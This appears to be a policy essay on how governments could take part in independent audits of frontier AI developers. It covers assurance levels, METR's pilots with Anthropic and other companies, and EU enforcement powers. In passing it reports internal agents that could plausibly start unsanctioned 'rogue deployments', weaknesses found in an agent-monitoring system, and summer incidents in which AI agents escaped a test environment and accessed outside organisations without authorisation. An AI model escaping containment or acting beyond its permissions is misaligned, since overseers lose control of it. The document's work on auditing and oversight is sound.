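# The government's role in verifying frontier AI: enforcement, classified information, security clearances, legitimacy and cross-border audit teams

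## What a frontier AI audit is and what the highest level of assurance requires

A frontier AI audit is an independent check of a company that builds the most capable AI systems. Auditors examine the company's models, computing hardware and internal records, much of which the public never sees, and report whether its statements about safety and security are true. The practice is new, and at the end of 2025 most outside testers still had no more access to a model than an ordinary customer. Developers decided what to publish about anything those testers couldn't see.

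Developers have reasons for withholding material. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive. An auditor can examine such material in confidence and share the resulting conclusions with everyone else.

Much of the vocabulary comes from a January 2026 report by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and co-authors. That same month, Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that presses for outside audits of the leading AI companies, Fortune reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI plans audit pilots but does not aim to become an auditor, Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI*.

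### Evaluation, verification and audit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Brundage and co-authors include systems that are within about a year of the best on a broad set of capability tests, so a system leaves the category as newer ones surpass it. They use capability rather than computing power or spending because it bears more directly on risk. They define a developer as a company that trains such systems or substantially extends what they can do, which excludes firms that only build products on someone else's model.

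An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write working attack code. Verification establishes that a specific claim is true or a commitment has been kept, even if the party that made it might deceive. An audit draws on both to check a developer's claims, systems and practices against standards, using non-public information. The auditor must be independent, which rules out a developer's internal audit department, however separate it is from the product teams.

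No evaluation can settle the claim that "no undisclosed training run took place". A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Testers can learn a great deal by questioning the models a developer hands over, but they will learn nothing about a model the developer kept back.

To verify it, auditors have to look at the hardware. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 AI chips. In thirty days those chips can supply 72 million chip-hours of computing. If the records of declared training, research and customer use add up to 66 million, then 6 million are unaccounted for, equal to about 8,300 chips running nonstop for the month. The gap may be idle time and repairs, or it may be a hidden run. To find out which, auditors need machine logs that they have reason to trust, and evidence that the developer owns no other chips and rents none. Brundage and co-authors call this work compute accounting.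 They concede that it is hard to do well, and that auditors at the lower levels of assurance will probably have to take claims about computing on trust.

The same example shows why they want auditors to examine the whole company. An accurate audit of one model can still mislead. A developer keeps many models at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product, and outsiders can learn little about those from a clean result for the flagship. After the test, the developer may also loosen a filter or connect a new tool without changing the underlying model. And good security around the public service offers little protection if a thief can copy the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from a research server and run it without any safeguards.

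### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much confidence an audit deserves depends on how long the auditors had, what they saw and what they took on trust. Brundage and co-authors sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The costs and dates below are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Auditors can detect | Auditors cannot detect | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
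| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal documents; written statements by the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Intentional concealment; undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of model internals; safety documents; computing records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Sophisticated fraud; hidden training runs; problems in areas not sampled | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
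| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs, if compute accounting is adequate | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware supply; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods unknown to the designers; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

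The authors attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates, and their dates for the two upper levels assume that large investments begin soon. As of January 2026, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They therefore recommended AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 matters most for the claim about training runs, because auditors try to detect deception by the company only at AAL-3 and above. At AAL-1 they have little more than the company's signed statement. At AAL-2 they gather their own evidence and can catch sloppy record-keeping, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the parts they sampled are representative.

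### Audits and pilots since January 2026

No audit published by early December 2026 appears to carry an AAL-2 or AAL-3 label, although the target date Brundage and co-authors set for AAL-2 has passed. The closest work is by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Brundage and co-authors counted an earlier METR review, of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, among the first AAL-1 audits.

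In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and to non-public information on how staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly could have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR did not assign the pilot an assurance level. The pilot examined companies and not just single models, as the higher levels require, but the assessment window lasted only a month, and any company could leave silently before approving the release of its information. METR also left out some unflattering remarks that were neither solidly defensible nor central to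 the assessment, and wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

METR went further with Anthropic in the autumn. Anthropic shared a private version of its August risk report and extensive internal data, and METR checked the company's conclusions against them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This was verification because the auditors tested a specific claim against evidence that outsiders lacked, and published a partial disagreement.

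Readers still have to trust METR for much of what it reports. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions. Redaction does not by itself lower an audit's level, because the level depends on what the auditors saw. But Brundage and co-authors propose that at AAL-3 an oversight body read the unredacted report and inspect the audit itself, so that the public need not rely on the auditor alone.

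By mid-October Anthropic had begun to give a METR team access like that of employees. It also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Sustained employee-like access could support an AAL-2 audit if it also covered information security, misuse and the company's decision-making. METR's two November studies covered only how much AI speeds up AI research. Money is less of a worry here than in most auditing. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, though it accepts free access and usage credits from developers.

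Another pilot dealt with confidentiality. Previously, either outside testers had to show their questions to the developer, which could then prepare for them, or the developer had to hand over its model weights and risk theft. In August 2026 AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without either disclosure. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how the tests ran on OpenMined's software inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. Both sides first approved the code. Then the encrypted questions and the model weights entered the enclave, and AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its run, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

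Google DeepMind (2026) says the method ends the old compromise, and it does for test questions and weights. But the method was used to evaluate one small model, not to audit a company. The enclave also ran on Google's own cloud, so someone who suspected Google of cheating would want to inspect the hardware before trusting the result.

Demand for outside checks is growing faster than agreement on what they should involve. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, AI companies pledged to bring in independent external auditors or evaluators. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord leaves open who qualifies and what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with checks of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and stands to gain from stricter rules on who qualifies, but the objection is sound. Stating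 an assurance level on every audit would partly address it.

### What AAL-4 adds

At AAL-3, the auditors still assume that their monitoring works as intended and that at least one of them is honest and competent. AAL-4 is for a party that expects the developer to exploit every opening and would not rely on those assumptions when the stakes are very high. Brundage and co-authors call it "treaty-grade", after the arms-control agreements under which inspectors have to satisfy an adversary, and they have in mind a possible agreement between the United States and China on baseline safety standards. They add that domestic regulation might also need this level if AI becomes dangerous enough.

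Several independently selected teams would audit the same developer and share no dependencies. A bribe or doctored software that compromises one team should then not affect the others. Inspectors would visit data centres and interview staff at short notice or unannounced, leaving little time to move equipment or rehearse answers.

The logs have to be tamper-evident, meaning that nobody can alter them later without leaving a trace. A common way to achieve this is to give each entry a hash, a short digital fingerprint computed from the entry itself and from the fingerprint before it:

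*h*ₙ = *H*(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone rewrites entry 500 in the log, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An auditor who kept a copy of the latest fingerprint will notice the mismatch. This protects whatever went into the log, but it doesn't help with a chip that never reported to the log or that reported falsely from the start.

The hardware checks include attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key built into it to sign a statement of which software it is running. The statement is only as trustworthy as the chip, so auditors would also take apart a sample of chips to look for tampering, which destroys them.

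The number of chips auditors need to dismantle depends on how small a violation they want to be able to detect. Suppose someone has altered 1% of 100,000 chips, and dismantling a chip always exposes the change. A random sample of 300 then has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If only 100 chips are altered, the same sample has a 26% chance, and the auditors would have to destroy about 3,000 chips to get back to 95%.

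The authors also propose bounties for whistleblowers who disclose theft or unaccounted computing power, and they want skilled attackers to try to defeat the verification system. None of this gives an absolute guarantee, because a cheating method that no designer thought of could still work. Much of the equipment is also not ready, so the authors made research and pilots on AAL-3 and AAL-4 a priority.

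### The statement on governments

Brundage and co-authors propose that accredited lead auditors carry out an AAL-4 audit, with subcontractors for particular tasks. In two sentences on the role of governments, they call government involvement "likely necessary" for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information, and add that the audit "may require" security clearances and representation from several jurisdictions.

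These are five different needs:

- Legitimacy: the people who have to rely on the audit accept that the auditors had the standing to reach a verdict.
- Enforcement: someone has the power to make a developer open its doors, and to impose consequences if it has broken a commitment.
- National security information: the auditors may need classified information, which a government has formally restricted because its disclosure would harm national security.
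- Security clearances: before people may receive classified information, a government has to decide that they can be given it, up to a stated level.
- Several jurisdictions: the audit team includes people from more than one country or legal system.

An audit may need only some of these. For example, a purely domestic audit could need enforcement powers but no foreign members. Security clearances may also conflict with cross-border teams, because a clearance is one government's decision about a person, and a team from several countries will include people whom that government has never vetted.

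The authors assert these needs with little argument. They do not explain why a strong contract could not replace legal powers, which secrets an auditor would have to see, or whose acceptance legitimacy depends on. Elsewhere in the report they favour audits that private organisations carry out under public oversight, so the two sentences describe an exception to their general view, which needs its own justification.

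Some public bodies already do related work. CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then CAISI until autumn 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps in the evaluation of frontier models (Daws, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, 2026). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

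## Which parts of an audit need a government

The case for a government role in AAL-4 audits, which *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) leaves mostly unstated, needs three premises:

1. Some risks from frontier AI are so serious that an audit's conclusions should hold even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors.
2. Conclusions that strong depend on compelled access to the developer, secret information about threats, and acceptance by people who distrust the developer.
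3. Only states can supply these.

Most of the disagreement concerns the third premise. Contracts, insurers, large customers and informants can each do some of what a state does. Where they are enough, involving a government mostly adds cost.

### Claims that have to withstand deception

The argument for the first premise rests on the harm a wrong verdict could cause. If a company understates how much an internal model could help someone build a biological weapon, outsiders may learn of the error only from an attack, whereas customers notice when a company overstates its chatbot's reliability and can leave. A developer racing its rivals also has a motive to hide bad news that could delay a release.

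The published reviews of Anthropic found weak evidence and careless reporting rather than fraud. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated AI research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to be informative, and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR found these faults without any legal powers, and it still agreed with the conclusion because later evidence supported it.

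The first premise is based on the stakes and the incentives, not on a record of deceit, and it covers a small set of claims.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, takes a narrower view of outside checks. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside assessments complement internal safety work but do not replace it. Under this approach, developers would decide when to bring assessors in and how deeply, and would give them only the information they need. The forum adds that few organisations can do this work well, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

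The points about scarce skills and missing standards are fair, but a developer that chooses an audit's assessor, timing and depth can steer it away from whatever it wants to hide. At least one member has since gone further than the forum. In October 2026, Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands. The forum also concedes that developers may lack the data or expertise for tests in classified areas, where governments could help.

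### What private arrangements can supply

Compulsion is sometimes unnecessary. If every safe developer admits auditors, people will infer that a developer which refuses has a problem, and that inference alone puts pressure on it. But this works only if safe developers have no other reason to refuse, and frontier developers do have one, because their training methods are valuable to competitors. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a developer that refuses is hiding a problem or protecting its methods.

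A contract can grant nearly any access that a statute could, including unannounced visits. In practice the developer has strong influence over the terms, which Brundage and colleagues say the public rarely sees. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days of access to the model. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

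Contracts also bind only the parties that sign them. To account for a developer's computing power, auditors need records from cloud companies and chip sellers, any of which could decline. The penalties a contract can impose are limited too. If a developer would gain $1 billion from a hidden training run and auditors have a one-in-four chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. American courts generally refuse to enforce agreed damages far above the loss that a breach is likely to cause, and a nonprofit auditor loses very little money when a developer deceives it.

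Insurers have a better motive to insist on honest audits, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk, but their losses stop at the policy limit. An insurer that has agreed to pay at most $500 million loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one. Developers can also go without insurance. Even this private route therefore depends on government decisions. Brundage and colleagues want governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require explicit AI cover from developers that sell to the state.

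Large customers can make an audit a condition of sale, and Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to do so, with the strictest terms in fields such as health and defence. This gives buyers leverage over products that the developer wants to sell, but much less over a model it keeps for its own research. A developer can also always turn down a contract if the revenue doesn't justify the disclosure.

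Whistleblower rewards can bring out facts that scheduled inspections would miss. A charity could fund such rewards, but it could not protect an informant from dismissal or a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million. The law protects those informants from retaliation, and the money comes from penalties that only a public authority could impose.

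Secret threat information is harder to get without a government. Security firms sell intelligence about hackers, but nobody can lawfully sell an auditor classified details of weapons design. Whether a private audit is accepted depends on the audience. A private auditor can earn the public's trust by publishing findings that embarrass the developer, but a rival government is unlikely to rely on an auditor that the developer's home country could pressure.

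An audit needs a government when the developer or its suppliers refuse access, when a test depends on classified facts, or when a foreign government has to accept the result. If the developer cooperates, private bodies can do most of the rest of the audit.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic as a test case

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how much access an auditor can get through cooperation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR kept the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

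METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR wrote that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Anthropic's own benchmark index gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

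The access also let METR, a private auditor, compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones without any help from a government. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

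The public still cannot check METR's main result. Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR wrote that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected. In the spring pilot with four developers, by contrast, METR reported that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. The difference is probably due to the subject, because competitors want to know how fast a company's research is going and why.

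Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the UK House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company refused on 4 December. White (2026), writing for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said the omitted material was too sensitive to share and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter of the same title. He argued that a reason for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

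A government on the audit team would probably not have produced a firmer estimate. METR had already seen the redacted evidence and reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, which left Anthropic's own researchers uncertain too. The public might not have seen more either, since officials also have to protect trade secrets.

A public supervisor with a right to read the hidden evidence could have told everyone else whether it supports METR's conclusions. Byrne's committee is trying to do something similar by letter. A regulator could also have required the same internal data from every leading developer, which would help explain why the factor drops from 1.9 to 1.4. And it could have checked whether Anthropic had shown METR everything relevant, which an invited auditor has to take partly on trust.

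### Five roles for a government

A government can take part in an audit at very different depths. The shallower roles leave most of the work to private auditors.

| Role | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Audits that customers and investors can compare; a floor under their quality | Rules that may lag behind the technology or suit the largest developers |
| Supervising private auditors | A check on lax or captured auditors; a second reader for confidential evidence | Another layer of review, which works only with access to the auditors' files |
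| Supplying secret information or tests | Questions about threats that private auditors could not know of | Findings that the public cannot check; a need for cleared staff and secure rooms |
| Joining the audit team | First-hand knowledge of the evidence; legal powers close at hand | Scarce experts; less candour from the developer's staff |
| Acting as sole auditor | No auditor that depends on the developer for money or repeat business | The full range of skills in one public body; a single point of failure |

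The role a government should play in an audit depends on the claim being checked. A private auditor working to a public standard may be enough to check that a developer follows its own security policy. If the claim is that a model gives no real help with building a nuclear weapon, a government could write the questions and grade the answers while private auditors examine everything else. To check for a hidden training run, government officials may have to join the audit team, because the auditors need records from companies that never agreed to an audit.

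Officials on the audit team can also make the people they interview less candid. An engineer might speak freely to a METR researcher about a near miss but ask for a lawyer if someone in the room could open an investigation.

The deepest role fits AAL-4 badly, because a government acting as sole auditor would remove the protection that several independent teams provide.

### How nine other industries divide the work

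Other dangerous industries have already had to split audits between public and private bodies. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 conference paper, compared nine such systems. They looked at:

- certification of civil aircraft
- authorisation of radio devices
- approval of medical software
- audits of public companies' annual reports
- risk monitoring of financial securities
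- audits of large online platforms
- cybersecurity at nuclear power plants
- cybersecurity at government contractors
- cybersecurity in the bulk power system.

All the cases are American except the online platforms, which come from the European Union.

The paper rates each case on seven factors. Four make up what it calls criticality: how uncertain the risks are, how much harm they could do to outsiders, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information needed is. The other three are the size and concentration of the market, the rarity of the skills and the level of public attention. The measures are rough. For example, the paper estimates public attention from Google News results. It then records who develops the audit, who collects the evidence, who judges it and who checks the auditors.

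Public bodies tend to do more of the audit work where the potential harm is high and a few firms dominate the market. At nuclear plants, they judge the cybersecurity audits and collect evidence alongside the plants' own staff. Private parties handle most steps in auditing radio devices and annual reports, where there are many audits, the potential harm is relatively low and the information is less sensitive.

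From this pattern the authors derive a three-step logic for assigning an audit:

1. Decide whether the audit is critical. If it is, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints. Auditors chosen by the company are acceptable only when people understand the risks well and the tests are standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of audits that need no sensitive information favours private auditors.
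3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

A private firm can run a standard multiple-choice test of a model's knowledge, because the test is cheap and reveals little sensitive information. A search for hidden training runs is expensive and exposes a developer's most valuable secrets, but only a handful of companies need to be searched. By this reasoning, a public body or experts it appoints should do the search.

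For frontier AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in model tests that concern critical risks, require access to a model's internals and involve sensitive information. They would leave audits of corporate governance, most security audits and simple benchmark tests to a private market under public oversight. This division of work can change. In aviation, healthcare and some areas of cybersecurity, private auditors could take over some of the work after public bodies had learned from years of access and written clearer guidelines.

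Handing audit work back to the company being audited is also risky. The US Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

The paper is better evidence of what governments do than of what works. The authors did not measure whether any of the nine systems was effective, and they state that nine cases cannot establish cause and effect. They assume that an audit system works well when the type of auditor suits the risk. They considered only civilian audits within a single jurisdiction, so the paper offers little guidance on an agreement between rival states.

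### An auditor of auditors

Accounting has a well-known model for the supervisory role. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. The board is a nonprofit corporation, not a government agency, but the SEC appoints its members and must approve its rules. Firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with the board. Its inspectors review a selection of audits rather than repeating them. They read the auditors' working papers and look for failures to gather enough evidence. The board can fine a firm or revoke its registration.

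Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. A government would have the final say on the body's standards, which would give it legitimacy, and the body could hold auditors to account by revoking their accreditation. As a nonprofit, it could change its methods at the pace of the private sector. They also recommend a tiered accreditation programme and public assessments of auditors' work, with funding from AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers.

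Such an overseer could be the second reader that the Anthropic case lacked. It could also examine how well auditors protect what developers show them. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

AI auditing differs from financial auditing in two ways. US law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, so an accounting firm that loses its registration loses that business. An AI auditor that lost its accreditation would lose business only if developers needed accredited audits for something, such as a licence, a public contract or an insurance policy. Financial auditors also work to detailed standards that took decades to develop, whereas AI auditors are still working out which tests are informative. An overseer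 that enforced a checklist too early could lock in poor methods. The PCAOB has also struggled to inspect auditors in China, and an AI overseer would face the same problem with foreign developers.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would give AI developers a reason to seek private verification without being ordered to. The state attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain a defence against some injury lawsuits. But developers would also have a reason to shop around for the most lenient certifier, and the attorney general would need enough expertise to recognise one. Brundage and colleagues propose standardised terms of engagement to guard against such shopping.

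### Staff and money

The main practical objection to giving governments the deeper roles is that they lack the capacity. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU may need hundreds of auditing staff if AI remains a high-risk industry with a few dominant firms. They scaled staff numbers at regulators in other industries to a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. They call the result a rough first approximation, partly because the size of an industry does not determine how many audits it needs. They also assume that a single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors. They want a high share of the staff to be technical specialists, as at the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex products directly and where specialists make up more than 70 per cent of auditing teams.

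CAISSI is much smaller than that. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million. In the six months to August 2026, METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million, though that money may have to last for several years.

Suppose a public body examines five developers for four threats each, with a separate team of twelve for each threat at each developer. It needs 240 auditors. If each costs $250,000 a year, they cost $60 million a year, excluding computing. The UK budget would cover all 240, but CAISSI's whole allocation would pay for only 40. If instead one team of twelve specialises in each threat and visits the developers in turn, 48 people are enough and the cost falls to $12 million, which still exceeds CAISSI's allocation.

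The objection is strong against making a government the sole auditor, but weaker against giving it the other roles. METR's study of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, and a supervisor could review the file in less time than it took to compile. Small, skilled teams can also find a lot. In a three-week exercise in 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

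A government can choose to spend much more, as the British figure shows, and the PCAOB gets most of its income from fees on listed companies and brokers rather than from taxpayers. Not all developers oppose a stronger public body. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

CAISSI would need more than money to become a capable supervisor. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, a successor resigned after a few months, and the centre has had only an acting director since. It has also stopped publishing its research, and some critics doubt its political independence. An overseer that could not keep its leaders or publish its findings would add little to what METR already does.

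Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited outside experts to call on when demand rises. METR already does something similar by partnering with UK AISI and giving the EU AI Office technical assistance. Such arrangements ease the skills shortage but make supervision harder. A public body that relies on METR to design its methods is poorly placed to judge METR's own audits, and it may struggle to find someone else to judge them because so few organisations are qualified.

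## Enforcement: powers to see, to penalise and to stop

Enforcement consists of three powers, and a government can hold any one of them without the others. The power to see lets it compel a developer to open its records, models or premises to inspection. The power to penalise lets it punish a developer that refuses access or makes false statements. The power to stop lets it halt a training run or keep a model off the market.

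Suppose auditors are trying to explain the 6 million chip-hours missing from a developer's accounts. On day ten they ask for the training logs, the machine records of which chips ran which jobs and when. The developer refuses because the logs would reveal its training methods. A private auditor can withhold its opinion or withdraw, and can publish the refusal if its contract allows, but it cannot get the logs.

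The three powers also depend on one another. A regulator always notices when a developer refuses to hand over logs, but it may not notice that logs have been doctored. If the fine is €600 million for either offence, and auditors have a one-in-four chance of spotting doctored logs, doctoring them costs the developer €150 million on average, compared with €600 million for refusing. A developer with something to hide would do better to hand over doctored logs, unless the regulator can check them against the machines or fines liars far more heavily. If the hidden run is worth more than any possible fine, only a power to stop will deter the developer.

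As of December 2026, governments have these powers over frontier AI:

| Legal system | See | Penalise | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Information requests; evaluations of models, including by appointed experts | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |
| California | Published documents and incident reports; no audit | Up to $1 million per violation | No approval or recall process |
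| New York (from January 2027) | Disclosures and incident reports to a state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for failing to file | No approval or recall process |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary access | Nothing specific to frontier AI | Nothing specific to frontier AI |
| US federal government | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | General law against lying to officials | Export controls, on disputed authority |

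### The European Union

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission all three kinds of power over general-purpose AI models. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office does most of the enforcement work. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended other parts of the act in 2026, did not change the four relevant articles.

The European Commission's current text of *Article 91* lets the Commission request the documents that the act obliges a developer to keep, plus any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. Training logs probably qualify, because developers must document the computing power they used to train a model and the logs are the evidence for that figure.

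If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the act associates with the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so a private auditor whom the developer had turned away could later evaluate the model with public authority.

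*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, sets out how far this access can go. The Commission may ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, at any level available to the developer's own employees. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

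When the Commission chooses an expert, it must consider any contract the expert has had with any provider over at least the previous twelve months. Many of the most experienced auditors will have such contracts, since they learned the work by testing developers' models, but these ties do not automatically disqualify them. Developers can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss one who loses independence or fails to protect secrets.

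These powers are weakest against a hidden training run like the one in the example. Article 92 gives access to a particular model, but a hidden run produces a model the Commission does not know about, perhaps on machines that host nothing else. The four articles also don't let officials search a developer's premises, which the Commission can do in competition cases. To find the missing chip-hours, the Commission would depend heavily on logs the developer had selected.

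*Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The text in force sets the same ceiling for refusing information or access, giving misleading answers and breaching the act's other duties, although Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gave a ceiling of 1 per cent for refusals.

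A fine would come too late to help the audit. Suppose the Commission requests the logs on day 12 and gives the developer two weeks to provide them. The developer misses the deadline on day 26, and officials take another 30 days to write up their preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, so the Commission cannot make a decision before day 77. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, so a developer cannot avoid one just by waiting for the audit to end.

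The European Commission's power to stop comes from Article 93, which lets it ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores the request can be fined under Article 101. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it sees a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the act. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention such interim orders, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission has given itself a power the legislature did not grant.

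None of these measures expressly covers training. A developer could withdraw its model from Europe and go on training the next one in the United States. The threat of losing European customers may still persuade it to hand over the logs, but that threat works best against companies that earn a lot in Europe.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers informal talks with developers and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

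Officials then began to talk about the stronger powers. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). He was responding to incidents over the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

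Both companies had given the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Some lawyers argue that the act exempts research, so the Commission has no power over incidents during testing. If they are right, a developer could also withhold the logs of any model it has not yet released. But the exemption can hardly be complete, because the European Commission explains that developers must report one of the most advanced models once they know they are building it, which can be well before release. The courts have not yet decided where the exemption ends.

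By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including how many incidents had happened and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter in which researchers, several civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories pointed out that the act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power, which the day-ten example requires.

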